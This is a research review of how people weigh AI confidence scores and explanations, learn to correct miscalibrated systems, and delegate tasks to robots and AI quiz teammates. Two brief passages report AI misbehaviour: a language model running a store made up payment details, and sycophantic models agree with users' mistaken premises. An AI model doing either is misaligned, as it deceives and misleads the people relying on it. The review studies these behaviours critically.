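An explanation could outweigh a confidence statement by giving people something to judge for themselves, or just by sounding convincing. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) varied explanations and certainty in a fact-checking task. The 208 participants each saw eight claims with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open. They chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation.

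| | People used the AI's verdict |
|---|---|
| Verdict right | 73.4% |
| Verdict wrong | 35.7% |
| AI certainty above 50% | 62.6% |
| AI certainty below 50% | 46.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57.8% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 51.8% |
| No explanation | 54.2% |

High certainty from the AI raised use of its verdict by 16 points and people's confidence in their own decisions by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The differences between the explanation groups in both measures could be due to chance. The evidence counted most. People said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, the explanation in 52% and the AI's certainty in 31%.

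The 16 points may overstate the effect of the certainty figure. The percentages were the model's real scores, so each claim always appeared with the same percentage, and only four claims had high certainty and four had low. If the documents for the low-certainty claims were more mixed, people could have declined those verdicts because of the documents, without considering the percentage. Some displays were also hard to interpret, since "False, with 31% certainty" could lead a reader to think the claim was probably true.

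The researchers had also redesigned the task to draw attention to the AI. In early trials, people judged whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and often read the documents but ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. Changing the question and adding a five-minute limit shifted their attention back to the AI. When people have good evidence at hand, they may have little use for the AI's answer or its stated confidence.

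The correlation of 0.425 between trust and reliance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also comes from this experiment. That figure is doubtful because Warren and colleagues also report a negative correlation in each of the three groups, and these can't combine into a clearly positive one when the groups' average trust was so similar.

Explanations made a large difference in another study, in which Cohen and colleagues gave students law school admission questions. Students who saw ChatGPT-5's answers with its explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answers. Showing the model's probabilities instead of explanations made no difference. Students who saw explanations accepted 89% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, the highest rates of any group. Each group had only 20 students, but a 24-point gain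 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Explanations did not help with the visual puzzles. When the 27 students got an explanation after seeing the AI's answer, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy stayed at about 49%. In the larger puzzle experiment, students who read an explanation corrected 16% of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw its probabilities corrected 37.5%. This difference could be due to chance.

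The difference is probably whether people can check an explanation. They can compare an argument about a logic question with the question's wording, but they have to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. Warren and colleagues suggest something similar about fact-checking. Earlier studies found that fluent summaries could persuade people of wrong verdicts, but the explanations Warren and colleagues tested quoted the documents and did not increase overreliance. An explanation should outweigh a confidence score if people can check it, but otherwise it may only reassure them, as the longer explanations did in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

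### Manner, subject and earlier answers

The effect of a hedge can also depend on who or what seems to be speaking. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this in three experiments with 50 people each, using a version of the capital-cities game where people see only the opening of an AI's answer.

In one experiment, an AI began half of its answers with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", and an otherwise identical AI did not. The greetings raised ratings of warmth by 33% but reliance by only 1.7 points on average. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance, but this is between people who rated the AI's competence differently, so it is not an effect of friendliness. People who are inclined to rely on a system may also rate it as more competent.

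In another experiment, one AI mixed moderate phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", with very confident ones, and another mixed the same moderate phrases with hedges. People relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when the AI was otherwise confident and 57% when it was otherwise unsure. They seem to have judged each phrase against the AI's usual way of talking, so "pretty sure" sounded more confident from the AI that otherwise hedged. This is sensible if systems use the same words differently, as they do, but it would be a mistake if "pretty sure" answers were equally accurate from both AIs.

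This result is also evidence that people don't simply rely more on an AI they see as more competent. They rated the unsure AI as less competent than the confident one (2.45 against 3.35 out of 5), and fewer wanted to work with it again (40% against 74%), but they relied more on its moderate phrases.

The third experiment varied the subject of the questions. People relied on moderately confident answers about 59% of the time in mathematics and algebra, compared with 50% to 53% in philosophy, religion and law. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as calculators, but they did not test this explanation. People may instead have felt less able to find the mathematical answers elsewhere.

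All of these effects are much smaller than the effect of the wording itself. In the experiment on earlier answers, people relied on the AI after 95% of the very confident openings and 10% of the hedged ones, though this game, like the earlier one, exaggerates the effect of wording. Manner and setting matter mainly for phrases in the middle of the scale, which people also find hardest to interpret.

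### Why people seem to ignore the statement

Someone whose decision doesn't follow the AI's stated confidence may not have noticed it, may have noticed it but had better information, or may have wanted to use it but not known how to combine it with everything else. Making the display larger would help only in the first case, and the second doesn't need correcting.

Asking people how likely the AI is to be right can show whether they noticed its confidence scores. Rechkemmer and Yin asked this after every prediction, and participants' estimates rose with the scores, so they had noticed them. But the repeated question would have drawn attention to the scores, so ordinary users may notice them less. People's own accounts of their decisions are weaker evidence. Warren and colleagues' participants cited the AI's certainty in fewer than a third of their decisions, but it may have influenced other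 decisions too.

Researchers can tell good reasons for discounting a confidence statement from bad ones only if they know what a person could have achieved with the same information. Someone is right to disregard a score of 90% if they have read a document that contradicts the AI, or have learned that the system's scores are equally high when it is wrong. In both cases, the person is using the score as evidence and giving it the little weight it deserves.

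The clearest sign that people have trouble combining information comes from Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, in which some students saw the AI's probability for every option. These students rated the display 4.42 out of 5 for clarity and 4.54 for trust, higher than other students rated either kind of explanation, so they had evidently noticed the probabilities and did not distrust them. Yet they rejected correct answers that a simple rule would have accepted using only the gap between the two highest probabilities.

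## Whether people learn to correct a system that misjudges itself

The students in Cohen and colleagues' study each saw only ten puzzles, so they had little chance to learn how to interpret the AI's probabilities. Someone who uses the same system every day might notice that it is usually right about 60% of the time when it says 80%, and adjust. Experience might also teach this better than a warning, since people trusted an AI's predictions less when Li and colleagues told them that its confidence scores understated its accuracy.

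### Fifty answers with immediate feedback

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers measured how people learn to correct for an AI that misjudges itself. In the study, 200 people each completed 50 trials. On each trial, they watched a one-second animation of colored dots, then saw an AI's answer about which color had the most dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct and immediately found out whether their judgment was right. The colors always had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

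The AI was right half the time for everyone, but each person saw one of four versions of its confidence, assigned at random.

| AI's confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
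| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People judged 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers to be correct in the first ten trials, but 19% in the last ten. By then they did as well with an overconfident or underconfident AI as with the standard one.

The reversed version was much harder. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who saw it failed to get above 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Real systems can have this fault in a milder form. In Duan and colleagues' data, GPT-4o was right less often when it wrote "very likely" than when it wrote "I think".

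### How the learning might work

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence *c* into a perceived accuracy *v*:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The logarithms are log-odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The intercept *b* is baseline trust, and a higher value means the person reads every score as higher. The slope *w* is sensitivity to confidence. If *w* is zero, the person ignores the score, and if it is negative, they think the system is less likely to be right when its confidence is higher. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value.

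On average, people started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41, so they read a stated 60% as 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.41 = 0.88 in log-odds, or about 71%. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, *b* had fallen to about −1.9 and *w* had risen to about 2.8. They then read the same 60% as −0.76 in log-odds, or about 32%. The last column of the table gives the AI's actual accuracy at each score, calculated from the distributions that generated its confidence.

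| Overconfident AI states | Reading at the start | Reading after 50 trials | AI actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | under 1% |
| 60% | 71% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 26% |
| 80% | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% | over 99% |

People corrected the AI's stated confidence in the right direction but not far enough. This did little harm to their decisions, because they only had to judge whether an answer was more likely right than wrong, and they misjudged that only when the AI stated 70% confidence, which it seldom did.

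The model's estimates of how people read the scores may understate what they had learned. The model assumes that someone who reads a score as a 32% chance of being correct will answer "correct" on 32% of such trials, although a person who believed this should always answer "wrong". The estimates therefore count lapses of attention as uncertainty about what the score means.

Both *b* and *w* change after every trial. If *g* is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, the surprise is δ = *g* − *v*, and

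$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,\delta, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,\delta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates α set how much a person adjusts after each surprise, and they can differ between right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, the rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. Suppose a new user sees a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 70%, which she had read as 77%. Her baseline trust *b* drops by 0.46 × 0.77, from 0.60 to 0.25, while *w* hardly changes. She will now read a stated 60% as 63% instead of 71%. A wrong answer at a stated 30% would have lowered *b* by only 0.23 because she expected less of it, so mistakes reduce baseline trust more when the AI's stated confidence is higher.

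With the underconfident AI, the pattern reversed, and baseline trust moved faster after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people prioritize the outcomes that reveal most about the AI's bias. The learning rates for sensitivity support this less strongly. The overconfident AI's wrong answers clustered around 50%, where the log-odds are near zero, so they could hardly change *w* at any learning rate, and the rate is hard to estimate from the data.

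In the reversed group, the people who learned ended with an average slope of −2.15, and the others ended with 0.01. The others had stopped believing the AI's stated confidence but had not begun to interpret it in reverse.

Individuals may also learn less smoothly than the equations suggest. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw whether an AI had been right and then reported how accurate they expected it to be. In 67% of cases the report did not change. Rounding may explain some of this. If someone believes the AI is 70% accurate, and holds that belief as firmly as if it were based on ten earlier answers, one more right answer should raise their estimate only to 73%, a change they may not bother to report. But people whose reports never changed ended an average of 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with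 21 for the others.

### Why real systems are harder to learn

In the dot experiment, the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC was above 0.99, except in the reversed version, where high confidence marked wrong answers just as reliably. Real models mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. An ideal learner could have told whether the AI was right or wrong for 97% of the dot answers. If the confidence had been only as informative as a real model's, with distributions of the same shape, that learner could have managed at most 64% to 77%. Feedback would also be noisier, because even someone who had learned the correct rule would see many confident answers turn out wrong and many doubtful ones turn out right.

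The AI was also wrong half the time, so each participant saw about 25 errors. A user of a system that is right 95% of the time would see that many only after about 500 answers. The experiment was a single session of about nine minutes, so it doesn't show whether people remember what they learned a week later.

Participants in the dot experiment had no knowledge of their own to use. This could have made learning harder, because knowledge helps people spot errors, or easier, because knowledge can get in the way of using advice. When Yaniv and colleagues (2012) had people estimate the calories in foods from other people's opinions, those who could form their own estimate first clung to it and were therefore less accurate than those who couldn't. Experts may therefore be worse than the dot experiment's participants at learning to use an AI's scores.

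### Human advisers whose calibration becomes known

Psychologists first studied this problem with human advisers. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damages a confident witness's credibility more than an unsure one's. In one version, described in The Psychologist, people read testimony from two witnesses to a car accident and found the confident one more credible. After learning that both had been mistaken about something else that day, they found the unsure one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue that this happens because people presume confidence is justified until they get evidence about how well it matches accuracy.

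People may rate an adviser as less credible and still follow the advice just as much. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) measured both in *Cheap talk and credibility*. In their second study, 377 people estimated strangers' weights from five photographs, with help from an adviser. The adviser was about 95% or 30% confident, and was either right every time or wrong every time. Some people learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some never did, and some could trade a lottery ticket for that information.

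With free feedback, people rated the confident but wrong adviser as the least credible. But how far they moved their estimates depended on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence had no detectable effect. They moved 82% of the way towards the advice of accurate advisers and 53% towards that of inaccurate ones. Without feedback, accuracy made no difference (77% and 79%), but people moved 93% of the way towards the advice of confident advisers and 60% towards that of unsure ones.

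When people had to pay for feedback, they bought it only 22% of the time, and less often for confident advisers than for unsure ones (an average of 0.6 times out of five, compared with 1.6). So they were least likely to check the advisers whose errors would have done the most harm. The same could happen with an AI if users verify only the answers it sounds unsure about, since they would rarely discover if its confident answers were unreliable.

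*Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) tested whether people can learn to correct an adviser's stated confidence, which is harder than judging an adviser who is always right or always wrong. Sixty people watched pairs of fictional advisers categorize pictures of aliens for 120 trials, seeing each adviser's confidence and the correct answer. They then placed 60 bets on trials where the two advisers disagreed, without seeing the pictures or getting feedback.

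In the main test, both advisers were equally accurate, but one was well calibrated and the other stated confidence that was about 15 points too low or too high. To bet well, people had to add or subtract those 15 points before comparing the two, but they didn't. They favored the calibrated adviser over the underconfident one even when both stated the same confidence, which is the opposite of the right correction. With the overconfident adviser, people on average made almost no correction, although individuals varied widely.

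The same people learned which adviser was more accurate, but not whose confidence needed adjusting. When two advisers were equally confident but one was right more often, people favored the better one as if that adviser's confidence were 13 points higher; the ideal adjustment was 15. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants similarly gave an AI's record much more weight than its confidence when deciding whether to switch.

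Li and Steyvers' participants probably succeeded because they had an easier task. They needed only a cut-off for a single AI, such as "believe it above 70%", and they learned after every choice whether the cut-off had worked. Stanciu and Fiser's participants had to correct one adviser's score and compare it with another's, and they got no more feedback once they started choosing. If this explanation is right, people may be able to learn when to believe one familiar chatbot but still be unable to compare the percentages two chatbots give.

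### How long a few confident errors last

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens after an AI's confidence is temporarily misleading, whereas the AIs in the dot experiment stayed the same throughout. People saw 60 made-up questions with an AI's answers and confidence. For each, they judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and learned the outcome. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was usually higher when it was right. On questions 11 to 15, however, some people saw only wrong answers with high confidence, and others saw only right answers with low confidence.

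People who saw five confident errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for people who saw none. The researchers then varied the number of errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Later earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
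| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

After five errors, people relearned how to read the AI's confidence, and their judgments of whether it was right recovered almost completely, but the amounts of money they bet on those judgments didn't. People could also bet on their judgment that the AI was wrong, so a small bet meant that they were less sure they could tell whether it was right, not that they thought it was usually wrong.

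Some lasting caution is reasonable, because a system that has failed badly once may do so again. In this game the failures did not recur, so the caution was expensive. A person who judges 90% of answers correctly earns an average of 8 cents per question by always betting 10 cents, about twice what people earned after five errors.

Five correct answers given with low confidence lowered people's bets less than five confident errors did, but they reduced later earnings nearly as much. People earned 4.2 cents per question after the underconfident answers, 4.0 after the confident errors, and 5.2 if they had seen neither. A developer who measured only trust would therefore underestimate the harm from underconfidence.

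Distrust also spread between subjects. When the AI made confident errors only in math or only in trivia, bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents, and bets on the other fell by 0.53 cents. Spreading distrust this way is sensible if the errors have a common cause, but it can lead people to ignore a system where it is reliable. Xu and colleagues found with GPT-5 mini that a chatbot's confidence can be informative on factual questions and useless on others. Users would therefore need to learn a separate correction for each kind of question.

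### When feedback is late, rare or absent

All of this learning depended on someone supplying the right answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that ordinary users often don't find out what the right answer was. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes besides the chatbot's advice, and some historical or political questions never get a settled answer.

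Students in one study discussed science, logic and probability questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whatever answer the researchers assigned. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the assistant was right in all of the first four rounds or wrong in all of them. Half the students learned the correct answer after each round. In the fifth round, the assistant argued against a correct answer that the student had been confident about. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint.

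| Students who adopted the wrong answer in round five | Assistant right in rounds 1–4 | Assistant wrong in rounds 1–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference, since the 10-point gap in the second row could be due to chance. With feedback, students became much warier of an assistant that had been wrong. But students who had seen the assistant be right four times were the easiest to mislead in round five. They had learned from feedback how reliable the assistant had been, and this couldn't protect them when its reliability changed.

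The experiment varied the assistant's record but not its stated confidence, so it tests only whether people learn to trust an assistant. Learning to correct its confidence scores should be harder, because people have to learn its accuracy separately for high and low confidence.

People who get no feedback can use their own confidence as a substitute. If someone is sure of an answer and an adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers who said either "I'm sure" or "I think". Even without feedback, people could tell the more accurate and better-calibrated advisers from the others.

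This works because agreement carries information about accuracy. On a two-option question, if a person is right with probability *a*, an adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 66% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. The advisers differ by 30 points in accuracy but only 12 points in agreement, and someone who is only guessing will agree with both equally often. Agreement becomes a better guide to accuracy when people weight each instance by how sure they feel, but they often ask chatbots about things they know little about.

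The method also fails when the person and the adviser make the same mistakes, because the person takes their agreement as confirmation. A chatbot can produce this agreement by adapting to its user. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe sycophancy as models agreeing with a user's mistaken premise despite having learned the correct information. Someone who judged such a model by how often it agreed with them would trust it most on the subjects they understood least.

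Jones and colleagues suggest that their design kept students from gauging the assistant's accuracy by whether it agreed with them. The students had been wrong on half of the first four questions, and the assistant disagreed with them on half, so agreement was uninformative. People may do somewhat better in ordinary use, on subjects they know.

Most experiments on AI advice give people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamined 74 studies that compared people, AIs and the two together. Only ten gave people feedback on outcomes, and none varied it to measure its effect. In studies without feedback, people working with an AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do slightly better in studies with feedback, although the difference could be due to chance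 and the studies also differed in other ways. Many findings about how people misuse confidence scores may therefore describe beginners. But most chatbot users also get little feedback, so they may remain beginners for a long time.

### When the model changes

A well-learned correction becomes a mistake if the developer fixes the AI's calibration. In Li and Steyvers' model, a person trained on the overconfident AI rejects most answers stated with less than about 66% confidence. If a well-calibrated version replaces it, that person will reject answers that are 60% likely to be right. A person trained on the underconfident AI would read the new version's 40% as about 80% and accept answers that are more likely wrong than right.

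*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) makes a similar point about accuracy. A doctor who has worked with an AI for a year may have learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update that makes the AI more accurate overall but adds errors on those patients can make the doctor and the AI worse as a team, because she doesn't know to start checking its output for them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) also finds that people become familiar with a particular model's behavior through use, and that a replacement with similar abilities may not immediately be as valuable to them.

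Users have few ways to find out that a correction is out of date. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers seldom publish calibration results, so people usually can't look up whether a new version's confidence is higher or lower. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research showing that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and evidence that just telling people about an update can help repair trust after failures. A notice might also prompt them to test their old assumptions, but they still wouldn't know what the new correction should be.

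A model's stated confidence can shift even within one conversation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated confidence in the first and fifth turns. Confidence fell in Claude Sonnet 4.6, hardly changed in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and rose in GPT-5.2 by an amount that could be due to chance. Calibration error grew significantly in two of the three models. A user who has learned to adjust for the confidence a model states in its first answer may therefore need a different adjustment by the fifth.

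## What a self-assessment does when a whole task is handed over

People can correct for an AI's misjudged confidence only after they have seen how some of its answers turned out. When they delegate a whole task, they have to decide whether to rely on the AI before it has produced an answer. They have only the system's self-assessment, its record on earlier tasks and their general beliefs about it, whereas someone deciding whether to adopt an existing answer can compare it with their own, read the AI's reasons or open its sources.

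Errors can also do damage sooner when a system has been delegated a task, because it acts on its own answers without waiting for a person to do so. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which a language model ran a small store for a month. The model made up payment details, sold some items for less than they had cost, and let people talk it into unjustified discounts.

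However, people rarely hand over a task completely. They may approve a plan before the system starts, watch it work, or take back control. Experiments on delegation differ in how much of this they allow.

### A robot that rehearses the task

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports an experiment in which 155 people recruited online guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could see only the area around the robot and the places it had already been. They could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort, and they could switch drivers at any time. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure. Debris knocked the robot off course, but only when it was driving itself.

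Participants started each task with five bonus points. They lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they aborted, and 0.1 for every move they steered. If the robot arrived without their steering, they kept all five. Handing over the whole drive earned more on average than aborting whenever the robot's chance of success was above 40%. Steering across the full width of the grid took at least 30 moves, so participants who did this lost at least as many points as they would have by aborting.

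Before some tasks, participants read a sentence such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The confidence label was one of five, from "very bad" to "very good". To choose it, the robot's software simulated the drive 100 times. A simulated run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for hitting a crater and one for each move. The researchers counted any run that scored below zero as undesirable.

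The software then compared the gains with the losses. Let *G* be the sum of all the positive scores divided by 100, and *L* the sum of all the negative scores, without the minus sign, divided by 100. The published formula can't produce the negative values that stand for "bad" and "very bad", so a step is probably missing. If it uses the logarithm of *G*/*L*, as the range that the researchers give for the ratio suggests, the score simplifies to

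$$\text{score} = \frac{G - L}{G + L}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and the labels change at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose that out of 100 simulated runs, 80 reach the goal in 35 moves, for 65 points each, and 20 hit a crater after 15 moves, for −115 each. *G* is then 52 and *L* is 23, so the score is 0.39 and the label is "good". With 60 successes, the score is −0.08 and the label is "fair". With 45, the score is −0.37 and the label is "bad", although letting the robot drive would still have earned participants more than aborting. The label was based on the robot's own scoring, which differed from the participants' payoffs.

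The researchers randomly assigned each participant either these informed reports or randomly drawn labels, and either a competent robot or an erratic one that chose half its moves at random. Everyone also did a set of tasks with no report. The simulations used the competent robot's driving rules, so even the informed reports may have been too optimistic about the erratic robot.

### Fewer failures and more aborts

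Participants failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none, and aborted more often. The test covered successes, failures and aborts together, so it doesn't show that more robots reached the goal.

An accurate report can be useful even if it lowers the number of successes. Imagine that half the maps are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Someone who can't tell them apart and always lets the robot drive will succeed on 55% of maps and average 2.75 points. If an accurate report leads them to abort on the hard maps, they will succeed on only 45%, but they will fail on 5% instead of 45% and average 3.25 points.

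The reports had a fairly small effect. Conlon and colleagues give its strength as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), but their test result for 904 tasks gives 0.15. The robot's driving ability had an effect of about 0.35. The analysis also treats every task as independent, although each person did several, so the results are less certain than the very small p-values suggest.

Informed reports did not significantly raise self-reported trust. Ratings of the robot's capability were slightly higher with a report than without one (p = 0.06), and ratings of its reliability hardly differed (p = 0.25). Competent driving raised both ratings by about a standard deviation. The researchers suggest that participants may have been rating only how well the robot drove, not how well it assessed itself. But a report can be useful without raising trust overall, because an accurate one should make people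 trust the robot less on a hard map and more on an easy one.

### How people responded to random reports

To measure who did the driving, the researchers counted the moves made by the robot and by the person:

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{person}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{person}}}$$

A value of 1 means the robot made every move, −1 means the person did, and 0.5 means the robot made three-quarters of them.

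With informed reports, people steered more when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". This could have happened even if nobody had read the labels, because the low labels went with the more dangerous maps and people may have taken over when they saw craters ahead. Random labels had no connection with the map, so if people also steered more when a random label was low, the label itself must have caused it.

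Conlon and colleagues observe that participants tended to follow a report "regardless of its accuracy", but they based this on informed and random reports combined and did not test the random ones separately. Their published results allow a rough check. The label explains about 24% of the variation in control among informed reports, and about 26% when random reports, which made up slightly more than half of the total, are included. If people had ignored the random reports, including them would have cut the figure to about 11% at most. People therefore seem to have followed random reports about as closely as informed ones.

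This check is weaker than a direct test because it depends on the most likely reading of two incompletely printed statistics, on estimating the number of tasks in each group from the totals, and on assuming that control varied about equally in both groups. Participants didn't know that some reports were random, so the result doesn't show how people would treat a robot whose self-assessments they knew were unreliable.

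Following a random report is worse than having no report. In the example with easy and hard maps, someone who chose between driving and aborting based on random labels would earn about 2.4 points on average, while someone who always let the robot drive would earn 2.75.

People still let the robot do some of the driving after a "bad" or "very bad" report. The researchers suggest that people may have been biased towards automation. The bonus scheme could also explain this, since people lost money on every move they steered themselves, so even a "bad" robot could be worth the risk.

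### Approving or canceling a delivery

Conlon's participants could change their minds halfway. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to complete delegation. The 255 participants saw maps on which a delivery robot had to reach a destination without being caught by a pursuer, and authorized or canceled each trip. They received a light penalty for canceling and a heavy one if the robot was caught.

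Participants saw a report on the expected outcome, a report on the quality of the robot's planning, both, or neither. Those who saw both completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups, and they trusted the robot slightly more. The planning report helps explain the outcome report. Israelsen and colleagues describe a case in which every simulated run scored badly because the planning software had not finished working out what to do. The outcome report correctly predicted a poor result, but on its own it could have led a supervisor to blame the map.

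Later studies from the same line of research had consistent results. *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports an online navigation experiment in which a robot's self-assessments improved performance and people's choices about how much autonomy to give it. The self-assessments also increased trust. Israelsen and colleagues report similar findings from a study with a physical robot.

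The simulated robots had an advantage that real ones lack, because they rehearsed in a model of the world they would then drive in. If a robot's map is missing a crater, the robot will cross that spot safely in all 100 rehearsals and report very good confidence. Israelsen and colleagues warn that a self-assessment relies largely on the system's own version of the task. They recommend comparing forecasts with actual results, for example by the Brier score:

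$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the forecast chance of success, and *o<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. A robot that forecasts 90% scores 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. A robot that forecasts 5% and then fails scores 0.0025, so a robot can get a good score by judging itself well even if it is bad at the task.

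A self-assessment can also go out of date once the task has begun, for instance when debris falls across the route. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, built a robot that keeps comparing what it observes with what its model predicted. It adds up the probabilities of the events that were less likely than the one it observed. A total near zero means the observation was very surprising. If the total falls below a threshold, the robot repeats its simulations and reports a new self-assessment. The researchers tested the method on simulated and physical robots and demonstrated it with a human supervisor, but they did not run a controlled experiment on whether the updates improve people's decisions.

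### Household robots

In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied robots whose software is meant to handle nearly any household request. Each of the 101 people in their analysis considered 16 tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator. They saw different combinations of four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate, the way it expected to fail, its success rate on a similar task, and a failure on a similar task. The estimates were real success rates that the researchers presented as the robot's own forecasts. Participants then watched the robot succeed or fail, with the odds set by its real success rate.

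Only the robot's estimate significantly improved people's predictions of whether it would succeed, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. That is modest, because the robots succeeded on about 66% of attempts, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. But the researchers inferred people's predictions from how far they agreed that the robot would succeed, and counting neutral answers as predictions of failure probably lowered the score.

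People became more comfortable as the predicted success rates rose. These rates explained 26% of the variation in both comfort and trust in the robot, while the number of pieces of information people saw explained only about 1%, so the mere presence of a forecast did little to reassure them. But those who felt surest that the robot would succeed had seen an average estimate of only 76%, and they may have taken a roughly one-in-four chance of failure too lightly.

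In their written comments, 31 participants preferred real results from similar tasks and 30 preferred the robot's estimates. Nineteen participants pointed out that past results are useful only if the earlier task is similar enough. The robot's estimates don't have this limitation, but 11 people doubted them. No one in the study decided whether to hand over a task, so the ratings show only how willing participants felt to do so.

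### When quiz players silence an AI teammate

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied delegation and adoption with the same people. In nine teams, 23 experienced quiz players competed alongside 16 AI agents over 24 matches. The agents were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers recorded 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions.

The delegation decisions came from questions whose clues got easier as a moderator read them out. The first player to buzz, human or AI, had to answer at once. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one given early lost 5 and barred the whole team from answering that question. An AI could buzz without permission unless its team had muted it, and muting lasted for the rest of the game.

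An AI that buzzes also takes the question away from its human teammates. If the AI is right with probability *p*, its buzz is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points on average. If the humans would otherwise have won the question with probability *h*, and the bonus questions and the humans' own wrong answers are left aside, letting the AI buzz is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{1 + 2h}{3}$$

A team that would win half of these questions should want an AI that is right at least 67% of the time. The AIs were right on 70.6% of their buzzes, and the humans on 80% of theirs.

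The AIs did not predict how well they would do, and teams knew them only by nicknames. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. Teams also muted AIs up to 30% more on topics that were hard for AIs, such as music and spatial reasoning. In one match, an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after hearing about a large-headed man in a colorful top hat. The right answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

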